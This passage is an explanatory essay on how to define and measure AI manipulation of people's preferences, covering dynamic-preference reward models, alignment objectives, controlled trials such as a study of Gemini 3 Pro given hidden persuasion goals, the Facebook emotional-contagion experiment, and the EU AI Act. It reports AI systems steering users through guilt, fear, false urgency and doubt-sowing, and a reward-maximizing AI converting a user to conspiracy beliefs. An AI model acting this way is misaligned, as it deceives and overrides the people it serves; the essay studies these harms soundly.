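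*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) considers the same problem when developers change an AI system's goals. The new version may approve because it learned something, or because someone deleted its objection. Researchers could preserve the earlier version and have both judge the same outcomes. A designer can't preserve an earlier Alice, but could record her judgments before the assistant starts work. The paper adds that a large enough change might produce a different self, which would bring the case much closer to Parfit's.

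### A lawyer who might become a teacher

Suppose an AI careers adviser talks to a lawyer who is thinking of becoming a teacher, and teaching would change what she values. The table shows how she would rate each outcome out of 10.

| Her preferences | Staying a lawyer | Becoming a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Now, and later if she stays | 8 | 5 |
| After a year of teaching | 3 | 9 |

Suppose also that the adviser manipulates her if it steers her to the outcome that the baseline preferences rank lower. If the baseline is her present preferences, steering her into teaching is manipulation and steering her into staying is not. If the baseline is the preferences she would have as a teacher, the reverse is true. And if we judge each outcome by the preferences it produces, she approves of whichever one she gets, so the adviser can't manipulate her.

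With an inaction baseline, the answer depends on the probability p that she would have become a teacher without the adviser. Her average rating is 8 − 5p for staying and 5 + 4p for teaching, and the two are equal when p is one-third. At 30%, staying scores 6.5 and teaching scores 6.2, so steering her into teaching is manipulation. At 40%, staying scores 6.0 and teaching scores 6.6, so persuading her to stay is manipulation. These averages assume that a point means the same to the lawyer as to the teacher, which philosophers and economists dispute.

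### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues build such changes into the standard model of reinforcement learning. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs and moods. T gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, and it can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state.

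A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. An AI influences the person if the probabilities of the person's successive cognitive states differ from what they would be if the AI did nothing.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At present, Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the same steps at 100 and −100. If the AI then stops, he goes back to his earlier view.

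Suppose the AI acts three times and Bob scores each step using the preferences he has at the start of that step. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30. An AI that maximizes this total therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at first.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have in such cases.

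| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Influences him | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences |
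| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Can still encourage influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses long-term costs |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the set | Someone has to select it |
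| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that every objective either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The objectives that leave Bob alone are right in this example but fail in others. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, for instance, the initial-reward objective keeps him one.

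The natural-shifts objective, under which the AI serves the preferences a person would have had without it, fails in a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. If the AI does nothing, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. The AI therefore pushes him into poetry and makes him miserable. In this case, using inaction as the baseline for preferences gives the AI a reason to change them.

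ParetoUD is short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. It requires

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ, π is the AI's policy and π_noop is doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another. The rule would stop the AI from pushing Derek into poetry. It would also stop the careers adviser from steering the lawyer either way if doing nothing left both outcomes possible, since one set of preferences would object to each.

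Unanimity among a person's possible selves doesn't guarantee that the AI's means are acceptable. Suppose Charlie drinks less water than he would like, and the AI can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD permits this because all of Charlie's possible selves rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

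The examples are tiny and use invented scores. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how its actions change them. Removing that assumption would only make the designer's task harder.

#### The same figures with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but exercise would energize her and make her glad she got it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give Diana exactly the same scores as Bob, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob, yet any rule that uses only the five parts of the model must give the same verdict in both cases.

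If a designer added further facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false, those facts would settle the matter, and someone would have to decide which of them count. This result is more troubling for baselines than the failure of any one objective, because a ninth objective using the same information would fail in the same way.

### Later work

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real cases. Besides bounded influence, they require "reflective endorsement", which limits how dissatisfied the person may be, by their final preferences, with the whole course of events. This requirement is close to the final-reward objective and has the same flaw, since Alice would endorse her unhealthy diet and only the other constraints could rule out what the assistant did.

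Relying on earlier preferences has drawbacks too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose assistants pull them towards a record of their past values while experience pulls them towards values that suit their circumstances. Suppose someone's values start at 0 on some scale, and circumstances change so that 1 would suit them best. Each step, experience closes 10% of the gap to 1, and the assistant closes 30% of the gap to its record. If the record stays at 0, the person's values settle at 0.25, where the two pulls balance. If the assistant keeps updating its record, the person's values eventually reach 1, but more slowly than without the assistant. The model is simplified and assumes that there is always a best set of values for the circumstances.

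Updating the record requires deciding which changes to include. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined how people's moral preferences shifted between sessions. Some participants relied on fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have stopped considering all the information, and then an AI should probably ignore the change. But they may instead have worked out what mattered to them, and then the AI should follow their later preferences.

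### Preferences about preferences

A person's wishes about their own preferences could help settle which preference changes to allow. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call these wishes meta-preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure likes a film but wishes they didn't, and someone who dislikes mushrooms might want to enjoy them. People also care how a change comes about. They may welcome one they bring about through study but reject the same change if someone else imposes it.

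Ashton and Franklin argue that baselines such as random recommendations can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. Asking could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise even while she resents the nudge, whereas Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. The DR-MDP can't represent such wishes directly because its reward functions score events in the world, not changes from one reward function to another.

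Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences first and then get permission. The designer would then need a baseline for meta-preferences, and perhaps another for preferences about those. The economist David George argues that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when both kinds change, meta-preferences can still serve as a standard if they don't shift to match the first-order ones. That may hold for ordinary advertising, but an AI that benefits from getting permission has an incentive to change both.

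If a chatbot asks a user for permission, the conversation may change the user's answer. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with a non-interactive AI control. The model's instructions named no values and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant. The effect was short-lived, but it could last long enough to affect whether someone gives permission. A designer could reduce this risk by recording the user's meta-preferences before the user has any contact with the AI.

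Some wishes also conflict with other interests. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. But a platform may lose money by respecting their answers, and some meta-preferences may be wrong to respect.

### Weighing past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If the lawyer gives her present self a weight of 0.7 and the teacher she would become 0.3, staying scores 6.5 and teaching 6.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, staying scores 6.0 and teaching 6.6. The arithmetic is the same as for the inaction baseline, but here the weights express how much each self should count rather than how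 likely it is.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but see problems with the weights. Someone who resets them at every decision may keep abandoning earlier plans. A person's present preferences may already reflect concern for their future selves. If the lawyer's 5 for teaching takes into account that she would come to love it, adding the teacher's 9 counts that fact twice. If an AI applies the method on someone's behalf, it also influences which future selves come about. A rule that gives more weight to likelier selves would let the AI increase the weight of those that approve of it by making them likelier.

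Pettigrew has also proposed a test for nudges, the small interventions institutions use to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may also judge themselves better off, so he requires the person to endorse the nudge both before and after it. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. So does Diana's nudge, unless her earlier judgment gives enough weight to what she will value later. Pettigrew's test allows for this because it uses the person's overall judgment, which can consider what they value at other times as well as what they want at that moment.

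## Finding out what people would otherwise have done, in experiments and in law

Most of the definitions so far depend on what someone would have thought or done without the AI. Researchers can rerun a simulation without the AI, but they can't do the same with a real person, so they use a control group. They decide at random who gets the AI, so the two groups start out alike on average, apart from chance differences. They then use the control group's average to estimate what the other group's average would have been without the AI.

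Suppose 1,000 users get the news assistant and 1,000 don't, and a month later support for the policy averages 55 in the first group and 48 in the second. The assistant raised average support by about 7 points. Researchers can work this out without a theory of how opinions form, and they don't need to adjust for a scandal during the month because it would reach both groups.

The 7 points are an average, so they don't show how far any particular user moved. Every user may have moved by 7 points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 35 while the rest stayed where they were. The figure also doesn't show how the assistant moved anyone. It could have lied, or told people something true that they didn't know. A researcher needs separate evidence about the method to call the influence manipulative.

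### A trial with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026) measures both the methods and the effects of manipulation. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on the Gemini 3 Pro model with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Participants gave their view on a topic on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again. They then had two chances to act on that view.

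| Domain | What participants judged | What they could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy | Sign a petition, or donate part of a bonus |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to see an adviser, or stake a bonus on their choice |
| Health | Which of two invented supplements to take | Ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

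About a third of the participants had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side and instructions to use manipulative methods. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. The rest formed the control group and read flip cards that also favoured one side, so they received persuasion too.

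#### How often the model used manipulative methods

The researchers looked for eight methods: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, sowing doubt about the participant's own perception, and sowing doubt about the sources around them. They had a language model label every response in the public policy experiments. This labelling model found at least one of the methods in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The labels are approximate, since the labelling model was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

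Counting these methods does not require knowing what a participant would otherwise have decided. The researchers did add a comparison in a separate set of simulated conversations, where a third version of the model had no side to promote and only helped the simulated participant decide. That version used manipulative methods in 1.9% of responses, compared with 22.3% for the version with a hidden goal and 64.5% for the version instructed to manipulate. The experiments on people did not include this third version.

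#### How many people changed their decisions

Participants who began at the midpoint or on the side that the model or cards favoured counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of each group with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

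| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
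| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In public policy, both AI groups differed significantly from the card group on everything except donations. In finance, they differed on everything except asking for an adviser. In health, the model instructed to manipulate made more people switch than the cards did, but the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US on almost every measure.

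The link between manipulative methods and people's decisions is weak. In public policy, the instructions more than tripled the use of manipulative methods but made no significant difference to any outcome. In finance and health, the instructions strengthened the views of more people, but the researchers didn't count the methods there. So they didn't find both more manipulation and more changed decisions in any domain.

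In the policy conversations, people changed less when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it attacked an out-group or raised doubts about other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer link, but with simulated users instead of people. The study ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios and scored how well the simulated user kept an independent judgment. That score correlated at −0.89 with the amount of manipulation. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so the result may partly reflect how that one model depicts the effects of manipulation on people. The study also had no control conversation, and a simulated user who gave in might also have given in to honest advice.

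#### What the figures show about one participant

In finance, 65% of people switched sides after talking to the model instructed to manipulate them, and 35% switched after reading the cards. So at least 30 in every 100 people in the AI group switched when the cards would not have moved them. For someone who switched after talking to the AI, the chance that the cards would not have moved them is at least 30/65, or 46%. It could also be close to 100%, because the people the cards would have moved may not be the people the AI moved.

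For the petition, the same calculation gives a range from 15% to 100%. A larger trial would estimate the ends of these ranges more precisely but wouldn't narrow the ranges, for the same reason that a drug trial can't show which patients the drug killed. Even when the AI did change a participant's decision, it may have done so with a good argument rather than by manipulation.

### How the comparison changes the effect

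The researchers conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They compare groups using odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in the AI group by the odds in the card group. When the outcome was a strengthened view, the odds ratio for the model instructed to manipulate was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health.

But that model strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The ranking comes from the cards, which strengthened 58% of views in health and only 17% in finance. The researchers acknowledge that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been strong enough to partly explain the health result. The raw percentages wouldn't give a fair ranking either, because the topics and starting views differed. The odds ratio of 1.04 for health means that the AI did about as well as some persuasive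 reviews, not that it barely influenced people.

Other trials compare AI with human persuaders. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) as finding that AI models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade. Such people are a much harder baseline to beat than silence, so an AI that is only slightly more persuasive than a consultant can still have a large effect on the listener.

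Suppose average support for a policy would be 48 with no message, 52 after a leaflet, 54 after a visit from a campaigner and 55 after a conversation with an AI. The AI's effect is 7 points compared with no message, 3 compared with the leaflet and 1 compared with the visit. All three figures are correct, but only the first exceeds a limit of 6. A party that would otherwise have sent a campaigner gains 1 point by using the AI, but average support is still 7 points higher than it would have been with no message.

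None of these comparisons isolates manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual content mattered more for persuasion than personalization or model size, and Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. An effect measured against a control group that hears nothing therefore includes the effect of ordinary argument.

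To isolate the effect of manipulation, the control group should talk to the same model, arguing for the same side without manipulative methods. The closest control in the Google DeepMind experiments is the model with only a hidden goal. In finance, the share of views strengthened was 7 percentage points higher with the model instructed to manipulate than with this control, and 32 points higher than with the cards. The 7-point difference may underestimate the effect of manipulation, because the model with only a hidden goal sometimes manipulated people too.

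### The Facebook experiment

An older experiment shows how a control group can be exposed to the same influence that people are worried about. Facebook's News Feed showed each user a selection of their friends' posts, which a ranking algorithm chose for relevance and engagement. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered this selection for 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

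Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. The experiment needed two control groups because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

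When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

The control groups still saw a feed that an algorithm had selected. If the algorithm had been making everyone angrier for years, it would have done so in every group, and the experiment wouldn't have detected it. The experiment measured the effect of changing the emotional mix of a ranked feed. To measure the effect of ranking itself, Facebook would have needed a control group with an unranked or random feed.

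The experiment caused alarm far out of proportion to its effect of one word in a thousand. Sunstein explains in *Manipulation* that people immediately saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings if it wanted to. The journal's editor, Verma, raised a separate concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, writing that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

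A randomized trial of manipulation requires someone to manipulate people on purpose, which is a standing problem for research on the subject. The Google DeepMind researchers used invented funds and supplements because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed a sample of Twitter users for a week without changing their feeds, and compared them with a statistical model that left out emotional contagion. The accuracy of their baseline therefore depended on the model.

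### When the AI reaches the control group

A control group works only if the AI doesn't affect it, and this condition often fails because people talk to each other. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. An AI that changes one person's mood or opinion could affect their friends in the same way.

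Suppose the news assistant moves its users by 7 points, and the users' conversations move their friends in the control group by 3 points in the same direction. The trial will show an effect of 4 points, and the more the influence spreads to the control group, the smaller the measured effect will be. If the friends instead react against what they hear and move 3 points the other way, the trial will show an effect of 10 points.

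Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. But assigning twenty towns of 1,000 people each provides much less information than assigning 20,000 people individually, since anything that happens to one town affects everyone in it.

As more people use AI, it also becomes harder to find anyone whom it hasn't influenced. Someone in a control group may have asked a chatbot about the same policy last week, or read an article that a chatbot wrote. Suppose AI systems have gradually moved average support from 40 to 48, and one more conversation moves it to 50. A trial will measure an effect of 2 points and miss the other 8. The result is useful for deciding whether to allow that conversation, but of very little use for judging the influence of AI as a whole.

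It is hard to tell from old surveys what people would think now if chatbots didn't exist. If average support was 40 before chatbots existed, that figure is a starting-state baseline, and people would have changed their minds since then even without chatbots. A better option is to introduce a new system in different places at different times, and compare the places that have it with those that don't yet. This has to be done at launch, because nobody can recreate the delay later.

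### The legal test in the EU

The EU AI Act contains a counterfactual test for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain AI systems that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) divide the prohibition into four conditions. All four must hold, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

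1. A company or other organisation places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

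The second condition separates manipulation from persuasion, which also changes decisions. According to the Commission, persuasion involves open aims and accurate information that people can evaluate. An app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language also isn't manipulative if its users understand this and freely agree to it. Manipulation doesn't have to be intended, since a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. But the Commission wouldn't count incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

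#### What "otherwise" means

The Commission describes the comparison in three ways in separate passages of the guidelines: what people would have done without the manipulative techniques, what they would have done without the interaction with the AI system or the deceptive content, and what they might have done if fully aware of the influences on them.

Different baselines can give very different results. Suppose a chatbot invents a deadline to sell an expensive loan, and 30% of its users take the loan.

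| What "otherwise" means | Would take the loan | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation without the false deadline | 22% | 8 points |
| The same conversation, with users aware of the trick | 12% | 18 points |
| No conversation with the chatbot | 5% | 25 points |

The first row best fits the wording of the Article, which requires the decision to result from the impairment that the technique causes. The last row also counts customers who took the loan because the chatbot truthfully told them about it.

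#### The average consumer

The Commission interprets the third condition using the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Under that directive, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. It doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision.

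Authorities use their own judgment to decide how the average consumer would typically react, though the Commission advises them to consult behavioural research. The test isn't statistical, so no particular share of customers has to be affected. In a 2024 case, *Compass Banca*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an average consumer can have cognitive biases.

For AI, the Commission asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average individual in the group that the system targets. This avoids having to establish what one particular person would have done, which a trial can't show. But the test works poorly for a system that tailors its approach to each user. If a wellness chatbot pushes everyone towards dangerous exercise and only 2% obey, the average user is unharmed. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals in such cases, and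 uses a similar chatbot as an example of a prohibited system.

The Commission's reading makes a violation easier for authorities to prove. The Article refers to techniques "causing" a decision, while the Commission requires only that this effect be likely. But the Commission also says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could demand stronger proof.

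#### Evidence that would meet the causal element

The Commission asks for an objective assessment that draws on scientific methods and on what is known about the system's real-life effects. The best evidence would be a trial that randomly assigns people like the chatbot's actual customers to a version with or without the false deadline, then compares how many take the loan. An authority would then need records showing that the deployed chatbot gave customers the false deadline before they decided. It would also need evidence that the loans were likely to cause significant harm and that the company could have foreseen this.

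By this standard, the flip cards in the Google DeepMind trial are the wrong baseline, because they remove the whole conversation. Comparing the two versions of the model is closer to what the standard requires, but it still wouldn't establish a breach, since the participants risked no more than a small bonus.

A company can run such a trial in a laboratory, because the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, where the evidence would be most convincing. A control group also helps meet another of the Commission's requirements, to exclude changes caused by events outside the system, such as a user's depression after a bereavement.

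#### When someone would have decided the same way anyway

If a customer had already decided to take the loan, then on the wording of the Article, the false deadline didn't cause a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. It didn't cause the harm from the loan either.

The company could still be in breach. If the deadline is likely to sway other customers, it meets the Commission's test whatever this customer would have done without it. The company's intent can also matter, because the Article covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. The Commission treats intent to distort behaviour as enough, even without that effect, but significant harm must still be reasonably likely.

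Some cases depend on how we describe the decision. If the deadline made the customer sign today instead of next week, they took the same loan but lost a week in which they might have found a cheaper one. Other cases repeat the problem of the two news assistants. If a rival's chatbot would have used the same trick, the customer would have taken a loan anyway, and a literal reading would excuse both companies. Comparing with a world where nobody uses the trick would avoid this, but the Article doesn't specify that comparison.

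#### Enforcement and amendment

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce it, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states the Commission had consulted a year earlier saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, mainly because nobody had experience applying it.

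Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation by the Commission proposed new prohibitions. The Commission thinks Article 5 already covers the most harmful forms of addictive design and manipulative AI companions, but it plans to keep monitoring both. It is not clear whether any authority had brought a case under Article 5(1)(a) by late 2026, or whether legislators had changed its wording since the report.
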